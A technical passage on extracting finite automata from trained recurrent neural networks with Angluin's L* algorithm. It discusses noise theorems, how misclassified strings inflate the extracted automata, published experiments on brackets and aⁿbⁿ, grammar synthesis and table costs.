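Casey's original proof that recurrent neural networks can robustly recognize only regular languages was wrong, although its conclusion was right. Maass and Orponen gave a counterexample to its reasoning in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*: infinitely many non-overlapping intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Casey acknowledged an error and published a corrected proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

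What rules out infinitely many regions is that noise gives them a minimum size. Suppose that a network has d values between −1 and 1, that noise can shift each value by any amount up to η, and that the network must never give a wrong answer. After a prefix, the state can then be anywhere in a box of side 2η. The boxes of two prefixes from different Nerode classes cannot overlap, for the same reason that a DFA cannot put such prefixes in one state. All the boxes fit in a cube of side 2 + 2η, so there are at most

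(1 + 1/η)^d

classes. For ten values and η = 0.1, the limit is 11^10, or about 26 billion. It is finite, but far too high to help L*.

Maass and Orponen prove a much more general theorem, that a noisy network can recognise only regular languages if its state space is bounded and the noise satisfies a mild continuity condition, however small the noise. This holds even if the network has arbitrary real weights and unlimited computing time. The network may also make mistakes, as long as its probability of being right on every string exceeds one half by some fixed margin. They also show that for every regular language, some network recognises it without error as long as the noise never shifts a value by more than some fixed positive amount.

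Gaussian noise is more damaging because it has a small chance of moving a state very far. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag prove that a recurrent network with such noise cannot recognise even the set of strings that begin with 0, though it can recognise the set of those that end with 0. In general, if a string is longer than some fixed length r, only its last r symbols can affect whether the network accepts it.

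This is because the noise gradually erases the effect of earlier symbols. At every step, with probability at least c > 0, the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the previous state, so the difference between the effects of two prefixes is multiplied by at most 1 − c. If c is 0.01 and the network must be right at least 75% of the time, the difference is too small to change the answer after 69 more symbols.

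Even under this severe restriction, the automaton can be large. A network with Gaussian noise can recognise a language in which membership depends on the twentieth-to-last letter, and the smallest DFA for that language has 2^20 states. The noise theorems guarantee that L* would stop with a perfect teacher, but not within a realistic amount of time.

They also do not apply directly to an ordinary extraction, because rounding on a computer is normally repeatable. The same string produces the same vector and the same answer each time. With random noise, the answers to membership queries could change between runs, and L* would need to take a majority vote over repeated runs to fill its table reliably.

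Noise can nevertheless reveal which networks depend on fine distinctions. Merrill trained networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings of a's followed by equally many b's and a final c. Without noise, the tanh network, the GRU and the LSTM all reached at least 99.9% accuracy on strings longer than those in training. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the state, accuracy fell to 49.9% for the tanh network and 53.9% for the GRU, but stayed at 99.9% for the LSTM. The theorems of Maass and his co-authors assume a bounded state space, so they do not rule out the LSTM's success even in the idealised case, where its counter can grow without limit.

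## How can a network trained on a regular language keep L* running?

L* stops at the small DFA of the target language only if the network has learned that language exactly. Strings that the network misclassifies create Nerode classes that the target language does not have, and a single misclassified string can add a hundred such classes. L* can run until the time limit even on a network that scores 100% on its test set.

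### How an error becomes a state

Suppose a network trained to recognise strings with an even number of 1s is right on every string except one, w, which has 100 symbols. A DFA that reproduces this error needs a separate state for each of the 101 prefixes of w, from ε to w itself, because adding the rest of w to a prefix gives the wrong answer, and adding the same ending to any other string does not. It also needs the two states that track parity for all other strings, so the smallest such DFA has 103 states.

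An error on the string se puts a wrong value in the observation table, in the row of s under the suffix e. In the target language, s may have the same row as a prefix already in the upper group, but the wrong value makes the two rows differ, so L* treats s as a new state.

Errors are most likely on strings that training did not cover, such as those longer than any training string. For example, a network that should accept the strings that begin with 1 might set a unit to 1 when the first symbol is 1, and accept as long as the unit stays above 0.5. If a small flaw makes each later symbol multiply the unit's value by 0.98, the value falls from 0.503 after 34 further symbols to 0.493 after 35, so the network rejects every string of more than 35 symbols.

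If the training and test strings have at most 30 symbols, this network classifies all of them correctly. A DFA for the target language needs three states, but a DFA for the network's language needs 37, because it has to count symbols up to 35. If the two letters shrink the value by different amounts, where the network fails depends on how many of each letter the string contains, so the DFA needs many more states.

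L* also queries strings longer than any counterexample, because each cell of its table joins a prefix to a suffix. Prefixes of up to 21 symbols and suffixes of up to 15 give strings of up to 36 symbols, just long enough to expose the flaw in this network.

### A simple model of a runaway round

A rough calculation shows how errors can multiply within one round. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that the network misclassifies each string independently with probability p. If the table has |E| suffixes, a row contains at least one wrong value with probability

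q = 1 − (1 − p)^|E|

We call such a row spoiled and assume that every spoiled row is new to the table. L* then moves the row's prefix to the upper group and adds |Σ| rows, one for each letter of the alphabet. On average, |Σ|q of these are spoiled too. If |Σ|q is below 1, the chain of new states soon dies out. If it is above 1, each generation of spoiled rows is larger than the last, and the round keeps adding rows.

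Take an alphabet of ten letters, a table with 20 suffixes and a target language with ten states, which gives 101 rows before any errors:

| Error rate p | Chance q that a row is spoiled | New spoiled rows per added state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.2 | two or three extra states in total |
| 0.01 | 0.182 | 1.8 | about 18 spoiled rows, then 33, then 61, and so on |

The threshold for this table is an error rate of about 0.005, and it falls as the table gains suffixes. At p = 0.001, the product |Σ|q passes 1 when the table has 106 suffixes. Since counterexamples lead to new suffixes, errors that are harmless early in a run can later keep it from terminating.

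Among other simplifications, the model leaves out the possibility that two spoiled rows coincide, in which case the second adds no state. With ten correct rows and 20 suffixes, only 200 different rows have exactly one wrong value, and at p = 0.01 about nine in ten spoiled rows are among these. As more of the 200 appear, growth slows, and the round ends at around 200 states, consistent with the earlier proof that every round ends. The next counterexample adds suffixes, which can separate prefixes whose spoiled rows had coincided.

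A real network's errors are also not independent. The same string can fill several cells of the table, so one error can change several rows. But some errors create no new rows. If a network that tracks whether the number of 1s is even enters the wrong state once, after some prefix, it gives the wrong answer on every continuation of that prefix. The prefix's row then equals the row of the opposite state, which the table already contains.

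### Perfect test scores and large automata

The clearest example of an extraction that keeps running comes from an LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to recognise simple email addresses. These addresses start with a letter, contain an @ and end in .com, in .net, or in .co. followed by two letters. The alphabet has 38 symbols, and a DFA for the rule needs only 13 states. The LSTM classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly.

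L* proposed a DFA with 134 states after 178 seconds. The teacher found the next counterexample in 4.43 seconds, and L* was still updating its table when the 400-second time limit ran out. On the training set, the 134-state DFA agreed with the network only slightly more often than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA can represent what this network had learned.

Some of the network's errors were easy to find. It accepted `25.net`, `2hs.net` and `5x.nem`, none of which contains an @. These strings have only six or seven symbols, so the errors cannot be explained by the strings being too long. But they do differ from the training data, where the negative examples were random strings and altered addresses. Few of those would look like the end of an address with no @.

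The simple model helps explain why a perfect test score gives so little protection against non-termination. With 38 letters and 20 suffixes, a round grows without end once the error rate reaches about 0.0013. An error-free test on 2,000 strings rules out only error rates above about 0.0015, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to strings like those in the test set, and L* also queries many strings unlike them.

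Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on random ten-state DFAs over three letters, with strings of up to 100 symbols, and gave each extraction 30 seconds. The following figures from their extended version are averages over ten networks:

| Architecture | Hidden size | Test accuracy | States in the extracted DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 91% | 67.8 |
| LSTM | 100 | 99% | 23.4 |
| LSTM | 500 | 100% | 10.0 |
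| GRU | 50 | 94% | 76.2 |
| GRU | 100 | 100% | 23.3 |
| GRU | 500 | 100% | 10.0 |

The average accuracy of the GRUs with hidden size 100 rounded to 100%, but the DFAs extracted from them had, on average, more than twice as many states as the target. L* never proposes more states than the network's language needs, so the extra states must come from the networks' errors. On harder languages with ten letters, where accuracy stayed below 80%, extractions did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

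These runs only partly support the idea that long strings are the main problem. The DFAs from the least accurate LSTMs agreed with their networks on 92% of strings of length 10 and 88% of length 50. For the GRUs, agreement fell from 97% to 92%. It was no lower at length 1,000, ten times the maximum length in training. For these networks, the mismatch was already present at lengths covered in training.

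### Networks that stop training early

*Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Kifer and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment comparing L* with clustering, which groups the network's state vectors and turns each group into a state of a DFA. The experiment used the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages over two letters, and four bracket languages. The networks were LSTMs, GRUs and two second-order architectures, in which the input multiplies the state vector. Training each combination of language and architecture with five hidden sizes and ten random starting points gave 2,200 networks.

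Another 1,400 networks were trained on the Tomita languages only until their validation accuracy passed 85%, and none exceeded 90%. The total of 3,600 networks matches the paper's abstract, but the appendix counts 3,200 because it includes only two bracket languages.

For fully trained networks on the Tomita languages, L* and clustering gave DFAs of similar accuracy. On partially trained networks, L* became unstable. According to the abstract, it produced more than 100 states for Tomita 5 and Tomita 6, whose smallest DFAs have four and three states. Tomita 5 requires an even number of each letter, and Tomita 6 requires the difference between the two counts to be a multiple of three. For LSTMs and GRUs on Tomita 3 and Tomita 7, L* did not produce a valid DFA.

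The paper gives the numbers of states only in plots and in the text, and it is not always clear which networks they refer to. For Tomita 5, it reports maxima above 200 states for three architectures and about 150 for the fourth, but these figures may be for fully trained networks, because they appear before the results on partial training. Clustering mostly produced fewer than ten states.

Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the more stable method. Their procedure favors it somewhat, since they extract five DFAs of increasing size from each network and keep the one that does best on validation data. The comparison also favors DFAs that are close to the target language. A four-state DFA can recognize Tomita 5 exactly, but it must then disagree with a network of 85 to 90% accuracy on 10 to 15% of the strings used to measure that accuracy. Clustering may recover the language the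 network was supposed to learn, whereas the large DFA from L* reflects real differences between that language and what the network learned.

A network with low accuracy can still yield a small DFA. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud trained an LSTM and a GRU on Tomita 5, and each reached only 83% accuracy. L* extracted a four-state DFA from each network, and each DFA agreed with its network on 100% of the test strings.

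The scores suggest why. Both networks accepted essentially all strings in the target language and about as many strings outside it. On the test set, which contains every string of up to 15 symbols, a network that accepted all strings of even length would get the same scores. Such a network would make many errors, but a small DFA can express the rule they follow.

In the same experiments, the 10-second limit cut off two runs at larger sizes. The target was the set of strings whose fifth-to-last symbol is 1, which needs 32 states. On a GRU with 88% accuracy, L* reached 45 states, more than the target needs. On an LSTM with 99% accuracy, it reached 28 states, and the DFA agreed with the network on only 68% of strings. This run may have just needed more time to learn the target language, since it had not yet reached 32 states.

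### Random errors and structured errors

Adding errors to a known DFA can show how the kind of error affects L*. Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022) did this with several hundred random DFAs of roughly 10 to 50 states in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*. They used Kearns and Vazirani's variant of L*, which adds one state per round, so errors lead to more rounds rather than a single round that keeps growing. The teacher tested random strings with an average length of 99, and the run stopped after at most 250 rounds.

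In one experiment, they flipped the DFA's answer on each string with probability p. They fixed each answer the first time the learner asked for it, so that repeated queries gave the same result. The learner had access only to the noisy answers. The table shows the share of random strings on which the learned DFA differed from the original DFA and from the noisy version:

| Flipped answers | Difference from the original DFA | Difference from the noisy version |
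|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.57% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.10% |

With only 0.1% of answers flipped, the learned DFA was much closer to the original than the noisy answers were, and removed about 94% of the noise. At 1%, it was wrong more than twelve times as often as the answers it had learned from. It went from more accurate than those answers to less accurate between 0.15% and 0.25%. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found a similar threshold when they changed random letters of the input rather than the answers.

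Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, the journal version of the study, that even at low noise the teacher rarely accepted a hypothesis and most runs reached the 250-round limit. After they merged equivalent states, the final DFA had on average 67 states at 0.1% noise and 183 at 1%, compared with 20 to 60 states in the original DFAs.

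Many of the extra states at low noise affect very few strings. Ye and colleagues saved a hypothesis every ten rounds and, at the end, chose the smallest one that was almost identical to the last. This reduced the average number of states from 67 to 45 at 0.1% noise without reducing accuracy. At 1% noise, it reduced the average by less than one state.

The results differed when the errors followed a rule. Khmelnitsky and colleagues gave each letter a number and accepted any string whose numbers totaled zero or less, along with every string the original DFA accepted. As with open brackets, no DFA can keep track of such a total in general. In the group of DFAs where this rule changed 0.14% of answers on average, the learned DFA differed from the original on 0.21% of strings and from the altered version on 0.12%. With 0.15% random noise, the learned DFA differed from the original on only 0.027%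 of strings.

The learner had therefore begun to learn the counting rule. This happened at every noise level tested, down to an average of 0.025%. The rule affects many related strings in the same way, so a new state that captures part of it also gives the right answer on strings the learner has not yet seen. A state that records one random flip does not help with any other string.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues support this distinction by proving that if a DFA's answers are randomly flipped, almost surely no program can enumerate the resulting language. Suppose each answer is flipped independently with probability p, where 0 < p < 1/2. Any fixed language then matches the noisy answers on the first n strings with probability at most (1 − p)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. There are only countably many programs, so the probability that any of them enumerates the noisy language is zero. The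 noisy language is therefore almost surely not regular, and L* with a perfect teacher would never stop.

A trained network is a program, so its errors cannot be random in this strict sense. They may still be irregular enough to behave like random noise over a run of a few hundred rounds. A unit that slowly loses its value causes structured errors, while the email network's mistakes seem harder to summarise. Ye and colleagues leave testing whether L* filters out the errors of recurrent networks to future work.

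### A teacher that misses the errors

Whether the run stops at the target's DFA also depends on how many strings the teacher tests. Suppose L* proposes this DFA, and each string the teacher independently samples has probability p of being one on which the network and the DFA disagree. The teacher then finds no disagreement in m strings with probability (1 − p)^m, in which case the run ends.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues let the number of test strings grow with the round number r:

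m = (ln(1/δ) + (r + 1) ln 2) / ε, rounded up

This choice ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an accepted hypothesis differs from the network on at most a fraction ε of such strings. They set both ε and δ to 0.005, so the teacher draws 1,199 strings for the first hypothesis (r = 0) and 6,605 for the fortieth. With both set to 0.05, it would draw only 615 for the fortieth.

If the fortieth hypothesis is the target's DFA, the chance that the teacher accepts it is as follows:

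| Share of strings the network gets wrong | Test of 615 strings | Test of 6,605 strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 54% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94% | 52% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 94% |

With 0.1% errors, the looser test stops the run more than half the time, while the stricter one almost always finds a counterexample. This explains why most runs in the noise experiments continued to the round limit even when the hypothesis was very close to the original DFA. With 0.1% errors, the original DFA would have met the stated tolerance of 0.5%, but the teacher rejects a hypothesis as soon as it finds one error.

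A sampling teacher can also stop the run before L* has learned the target language. On the email network, Weiss and colleagues' random sampler found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the address they had supplied at the start. Their own teacher, which uses the network's state vectors, found seven more in about 26 seconds. Random strings almost never resemble an email address, and among strings of seven symbols, the shortest possible length for an address, only about one in 61 million follows the rule. A hypothesis that captures almost none of the rule for email addresses can therefore pass a long random test.

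Wickramasinghe and colleagues' teacher checks strings in order instead, but none longer than the maximum training length, which was 15 symbols, or 10 for three-letter alphabets. For 48 of their 54 networks, the extracted DFA agreed with the network on 100% of test strings, to the nearest percent, and none of these DFAs had more than 11 states. The test strings had the same maximum length, so this result does not show how the networks behave on longer ones.

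For the network with the shrinking unit, a teacher that checks every string of up to 30 symbols accepts the three-state DFA of the target language. A teacher that checks strings of up to 36 symbols finds one that the network wrongly rejects, and L* then builds the DFA with 37 states.

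## What do the hypotheses look like when the network has learned to count or nest?

At first, each hypothesis is usually right for slightly longer or more deeply nested strings than the one before. Weiss and colleagues describe four such runs in detail. In two of them, this pattern ended when L* came upon strings that the network misclassified.

### Brackets among letters

The first two runs concern balanced brackets over 28 symbols, which are the opening and closing brackets and the letters a to z. Letters may appear anywhere without affecting the balance, so `a(a)ba` is in the language. They add no Nerode classes, so a DFA that is correct to nesting depth k needs k + 2 states, as in the bracket example worked by hand earlier.

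Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of hidden size 50. The training sets had about 44,600 strings, roughly 60% of them balanced, with brackets nested up to 11 deep. Both networks classified their training sets perfectly and were right on at least 99.9% of random test strings of up to 28 symbols. Each extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds.

The first counterexample was `))` for both networks, as in the hand-worked run. The next ones were `(())`, `((()))`, `(((())))` and so on, each raising the depth by one. For the LSTM, this pattern continued to the end. Its ninth counterexample was nine opening brackets followed by nine closing ones, and L* was still updating the table when time ran out. The last complete hypothesis was correct to depth 8, which requires 10 states.

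The GRU produced the same first eight counterexamples. The ninth was different:

`((((((((v())))))))`

The GRU accepts an unbalanced string with nine opening brackets and eight closing ones. The hypothesis at that point, which was correct to depth 8, rejected it. L* then built a larger DFA that only vaguely resembles the earlier ones and is not correct to any particular depth.

Weiss and colleagues attributed the error to the GRU overfitting to accidental features of the most deeply nested training strings. The GRU's counter may also have barely registered the ninth bracket, since a GRU can distinguish high counts only by very small differences. But a network with that fault should also accept the string without the v, which is one symbol shorter. The teacher returns the shortest counterexample it finds, so it would have returned that string if it had found it. Since its search can miss strings,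 this one error doesn't settle whether the count or the letter was the cause.

The same networks also show how much the series depends on the teacher. In a second pair of extractions, the teacher drew up to 1,000 random strings of each length, starting from length 1, until it found an error:

| Network | Teacher | Counterexamples | Greatest depth reached | Agreement on the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
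| GRU | uses state vectors | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | uses state vectors | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random strings | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

The random teacher took 231.5 seconds to find its last counterexample for the LSTM, `((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew`. Nested brackets are very rare in random strings. To refute the hypothesis that is correct to depth 1, the teacher needs a balanced string with one pair of brackets inside another. Only about one in 22,000 random strings of seven symbols qualifies, so 1,000 draws of that length have a less than 5% chance of including one. The other teacher reached depth 8 on the same two networks, so the low depths of 2 and 3 reflect the random teacher's difficulty in finding errors.

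### Equal numbers of a's and b's

Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM as a language model on aⁿbⁿ, the language of strings with n a's followed by n b's. A language model learns only from correct strings. After each prefix, it assigns a probability to every possible next symbol and to the end of the string.

L* needs a yes-or-no answer for each string, so the network's probabilities are compared with a chosen threshold t. The network accepts a string if it assigns a probability of at least t to every symbol and then to the end of the string. The network's language therefore depends on t as well as on the weights. If t is too high, even a network that counts perfectly can reject a correct string because one of its symbols was unlikely.

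With t = 0.1 and a limit of 400 seconds, the hypotheses were correct on aⁿbⁿ for larger and larger n, up to n = 20. The smallest DFA that accepts these strings for n up to k has 2k + 2 states, or 42 for k = 20. It needs k + 1 states to count from zero to k a's, another k to count off the remaining b's, and one dead state. Raising k by one therefore adds two states, while another level of brackets adds only one. A bracket DFA can return to the state for the lower depth after a closing bracket, because a new bracket may open there. The DFA for aⁿbⁿ has to count down through separate states because no a may follow the first b.

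In this run, the hypotheses followed the same pattern until the extraction stopped. The training strings had an average length of 50, or 25 a's and 25 b's, and the hypotheses did not yet cover a string that long. The run therefore gives no evidence of how the LSTM behaves beyond its training data.

Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, extracted DFAs from LSTMs trained to classify aⁿbⁿ and palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. The teacher tested random strings, more of them in each round. At an allowed error rate of 1%, L* stopped after 31 equivalence queries for aⁿbⁿ and 96 for palindromes, when the last samples, of 2,449 and 6,954 strings, contained no error. At an allowed rate of 0.01% and a higher confidence level, L* did not finish within five minutes, so the earlier runs had stopped only because the test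 was too weak. The DFAs generally classified short strings correctly and rejected most long ones.

On palindromes, accuracy fell off between about 9 and 20 symbols. Giving L* more time hardly helped. Beyond 50 seconds the differences were negligible, and the fall always began by about 11 symbols. Zuurmond suggests the language or the training data as possible causes. The language alone could explain it, because a DFA needs a separate state for each possible first half, as it does for strings written twice in a row. That means at least 32 states for length 10 and 1,024 for length 20, so L* can add states at a steady rate while barely increasing the length of the strings its hypotheses classify correctly.

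### Three types of bracket

Brackets of several types raise the same difficulty, since a DFA's states have to record which types are open and in what order. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU as a language model on 50,000 samples of up to 100 symbols from Dyck-3, the balanced strings over three types of bracket, with the additional letters a, b and c. They used a threshold of 0.01 and again set the time limit to 400 seconds.

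L* learned one way of nesting at a time from the early counterexamples: `(())`, then `({})`, then `([])`, and later `({[]})` and `{([])}`. Its 24th hypothesis, reached after 128 seconds, had 26 states. It accepted many strings nested three deep, such as `{([])}()`, but rejected others, such as `({()})`.

The list of counterexamples accounts for all 26 states. Eleven of the first 23 are nested three deep, and each of those begins with a different sequence of three opening brackets:

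| What the state records | Number of states |
|---|---|
| start (the network wrongly rejects the empty string) | 1 |
| nothing open | 1 |
| one bracket open | 3 |
| two brackets open | 9 |
| three brackets open, out of 27 possible sequences | 11 |
| dead | 1 |

By this count, each counterexample from the fourth to the 23rd added exactly one state. The 24th was `[([])]`, a balanced string that the GRU correctly accepts. It required one more state of the same kind, but the next hypothesis had 47 states instead of 27. That is more than the 42 a DFA needs to handle every possible nesting to depth 3.

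The extra states came from strings that L* queried while it was adding the new one. Weiss and colleagues followed the new hypothesis to one of its new accepting states and found that a shortest route there is this string, with spaces added for legibility:

`[ ( [ a ] ] )`

The last two brackets close in the wrong order, but the GRU accepts the string. L* could have come across it while filling in its table. The new counterexample puts the prefix `[([` in the table, and L* tries each prefix with every letter and every suffix. The previous counterexample, a round pair around two nested square pairs, requires the suffix `]])`. The new prefix, the letter `a` and this suffix form the misclassified string `[([a]])`. The wrong answer gives the prefix `[([a` a row of its own, so it becomes a new state, in the same way that errors create states when the target language is regular.

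The letter a should not change the DFA's state. In the 47-state hypothesis, the GRU's first mistake appears to be that letters do change the state. The unbalanced string that ended the pattern in the earlier GRU run also contained a letter. In the Dyck-3 run, the GRU accepted a later counterexample that opened two round brackets and closed only one.

### Telling steady from irregular growth

These runs suggest a simple way to recognise a network that has learned to count or nest, at least up to some depth. Growth is steady if the counterexamples share a form and each adds the same number of states. Someone who knows the target language can predict both before the next round:

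| Language | Next counterexample | States added |
|---|---|---|
| balanced brackets | one more pair around the last string | 1 |
| aⁿbⁿ | one more a and one more b | 2 |
| three types of bracket | a new sequence of opening brackets | 1 |

Growth is irregular if the hypothesis sizes jump and the counterexamples don't build on one another. The hypotheses for the email network in the previous section grew this way, and a counterexample such as `25.net` didn't help predict the next one.

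The hypotheses can grow steadily at first and then irregularly, because each round adds prefixes and suffixes to the table and L* queries longer and more unusual combinations of them. As long as the network classifies these strings correctly, the new rows match existing rows or add the one expected state. Once it misclassifies some, a single round can add many states.

A long counterexample can also cause a jump in size, even when the network has made no mistake. In another experiment by Weiss and colleagues on the same Dyck-3 GRU, the teacher drew strings of up to 100 symbols from the network's own predictions. It found a counterexample in under a second, but the string had 57 symbols and combined many kinds of nesting. L* spent the rest of the 400 seconds on its table and never submitted another hypothesis.

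With samples limited to 10 symbols, L* went through 23 hypotheses, which followed the nesting rule less clearly than before. The last one accepted a string of three closing square brackets and a closing brace. The GRU rejects that string, so the error was in the hypothesis. A suitable counterexample would have removed it, but the teacher failed to find one.

One can tell these cases apart by running the network on a short string that leads to one of the suspicious new states. If the network misclassifies the string, as the GRU did with the wrongly ordered brackets, L* has found a real error in the network. If the network is right, the hypothesis needs better counterexamples. If the last counterexample was much longer than the previous ones, the jump may only mean that L* learned several correct steps at once.

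Steady growth is good evidence that the network follows the rule on the strings L* has queried, but it does not prove that the network can count without limit. A network that accepts balanced brackets only up to depth 11, the greatest depth in the training data, has a regular language, as does the counter that sticks at 2^24. With shortest counterexamples, L* would produce the same hypotheses for this network up to depth 8 as for a perfect counter. The LSTM run fits both networks equally well. The GRU run looked just as orderly for eight counterexamples, but the ninth showed that the GRU was not a perfect counter.

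Both steady runs came from LSTMs and both broken ones from GRUs, which fits the theoretical result that LSTMs can keep a running count more easily than GRUs. But four runs on three languages are too few to confirm it, and the GRU for Dyck-3 had a harder task than the LSTM for aⁿbⁿ.

### Reading a grammar off the series

An orderly series of hypotheses contains more information than its last member, because it shows how each hypothesis develops from the one before. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) uses this information to infer a context-free grammar from a series of DFAs. Such a grammar is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a string of symbols. For example, the rules S → ab and S → aSb generate aⁿbⁿ for every n ≥ 1. Unlike learners built for nested languages, the method leaves L* unchanged and works on the hypotheses that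 L* produces.

The main step compares two consecutive DFAs. The algorithm reads the same symbols through both, starting from their start states, and marks each state of the larger DFA that has a counterpart in the smaller one. The unmarked states are new, and with the points where they connect to the old part, they form what Yellin and Weiss call a pattern, a small automaton with one entrance and one exit.

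For aⁿbⁿ, the DFA for n = 1 reads an a, reaches a middle state, and then reads a b. The DFA for n up to 2 adds two states. From the middle state, a second a leads to the first new state, a b leads from there to the second, and a copy of the old b transition leads from the second to the end. The new pattern is a complete pair ab, inserted between the a and the b of the first pair. In the next DFA, the algorithm finds another pair inside the second one. This repeated step becomes the rule S → aSb, which says that a pair may contain another pair.

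With brackets, the new pattern is a loop in which an opening bracket leads from the deepest state so far to a new state, and a closing bracket leads back. The DFA can go around the loop any number of times, so the grammar must allow several pairs in a row inside another pair. The algorithm records the shape of each pattern and where it was attached, so it can distinguish a language in which any type of bracket may stand inside any other from one in which the types have to alternate.

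Yellin and Weiss prove that if a set of such rules generated the series, and every rule and pattern in the set was needed, the algorithm recovers exactly that set. Real series rarely meet these conditions, because L* may add a wrong pattern when the network makes a mistake, or add several patterns in one round. The first few hypotheses are often completely wrong because they reflect only very short strings.

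The algorithm filters out wrong patterns by voting. A pattern gets one vote each time it appears as the new part between two consecutive DFAs, and the algorithm ignores patterns with fewer than two votes. A rule of the language should keep producing the same pattern, while errors should rarely repeat. Because the algorithm discards patterns rather than whole DFAs, a DFA with one wrong addition can still contribute its correct ones. For aⁿbⁿ, 18 DFAs gave a single pattern with 16 votes. For one type of bracket with neutral letters, nine DFAs gave six candidates, and the only one with two votes led to the right grammar.

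If L* adds several patterns at once in different places, the algorithm treats them independently. It takes the starting rules from the last DFA, after identifying the reliable patterns, so it doesn't depend on the early hypotheses.

Yellin and Weiss tested the method on 15 languages. They trained small two-layer LSTMs with hidden size 10 as language models on 10,000 samples per language, and allowed each extraction 1,000 seconds. This gave between 6 and 30 DFAs per network:

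| Type of language | Correct grammar | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| n pieces of one kind, then n of another | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| balanced brackets, including brackets several symbols long | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| variations, such as alternating types or neutral letters | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| total | 10 | 1 | 4 |

Three of the four failures involved pieces with alternatives. In one language, for example, each piece in the second half can be either ef or gh. L* learned ef in one round and gh in the next, and the algorithm could not combine the two steps into one rule. In the same run, a very large counterexample added almost 30 states at once, and the algorithm could infer nothing useful from them. In the fourth failure, the DFAs required a letter d between every pair of brackets, and the resulting grammar did not keep the brackets balanced.

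The partly correct grammar was for Dyck-3. It lacked rules for some bracket combinations because they had appeared too rarely in the series. One wrong pattern had appeared twice and met the voting threshold. Requiring three votes removed it, but Yellin and Weiss found that higher thresholds often excluded correct patterns in other languages. Results were much worse with no threshold.

"Correct" here means that the grammar matches the one that generated the training data, not that the network follows it at every depth. Yellin and Weiss point out that their method can find the right grammar even if the network generalises poorly, because the early DFAs cover only shallow strings. They want the grammar to extend what the network has learned, and suggest using it to correct the network on deeper strings.

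This makes the method useful for recovering the intended rule but not for testing whether the network has learned it. In the GRU run on single brackets, the orderly hypotheses up to depth 8 all suggest the grammar of balanced brackets. But the GRU accepts the string with nine opening brackets and eight closing ones, which that grammar rejects.

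## Where does the time go, and which limits should be set?

When L* fails to finish on a trained network, it usually spends most of its time filling the observation table and much less testing hypotheses. A single round can take a third of the run, so a limit checked only between rounds may take effect far too late.

### What one more suffix costs

Let S be the set of upper prefixes, E the set of suffixes and Σ the alphabet. Each upper prefix has |Σ| one-letter extensions, so the table has at most |S|(1 + |Σ|) rows and

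|S| (1 + |Σ|) |E|

cells. This formula counts some rows twice, because every upper prefix except ε is also an extension of a shorter one. Without the repeats, there are 1 + |S||Σ| rows.

A hypothesis with 810 states needs at least 810 upper prefixes. With a ten-letter alphabet, its table has at least 8,101 rows (the simpler formula gives 8,910). A new suffix adds a cell to every row, while a new upper prefix adds only ten rows, or 1,000 cells if the table has 100 suffixes.

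Some cells can be filled without a new membership query. The prefix a with the suffix ba and the prefix ab with the suffix a both give the string aba, so a program that stores its answers runs the network on it only once. In an example run on a small regular language, AALpy, a Python library for learning automata, made 85 membership queries while building its hypotheses and avoided another 120 by looking up stored answers.

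A recurrent network runs one step per symbol, so longer strings take more time. In *How to handle long counterexamples*, Kruger says that total learning time is usually proportional to the total number of symbols in all the queries.

L* also has to compare rows. To check whether the table is closed, a simple program compares each lower row with each upper row. With 810 upper and 7,291 lower rows, this can take 5.9 million comparisons. Garat, da Silva and Iturbide (2024), in *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Active Regular Inference Algorithms*, stored the upper rows in a hash table instead, so each lower row needs only one lookup. They made a similar change to the consistency check. In their tests, the new version was faster, and its advantage grew with the number of states.

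### Why long counterexamples are expensive

In Angluin's version of L*, a counterexample with ℓ symbols adds up to ℓ upper prefixes and therefore up to ℓ|Σ| rows. For ten letters and 20 suffixes with an average length of five, the cost is:

| Length of counterexample | New cells, at most | Symbols the network has to read, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 23,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1,130,000 |

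The second counterexample is ten times as long but requires about 49 times as many symbols, because it has more prefixes and they are longer. Many of these prefixes may lead to states already in the table. L* never deletes the redundant prefixes, so it also has to fill in their cells for every later suffix.

Even short counterexamples add many redundant rows to the L* table. In the LSTM run on balanced brackets with 28 symbols, the hypothesis that is correct to depth 8 has ten states. If L* adds every prefix of the first eight counterexamples, its table has 46 upper prefixes and nine suffixes, or 11,601 cells. With one prefix per state, 2,529 cells would be enough. At depth 16, the full table would have 73,321 cells, more than six times as many.

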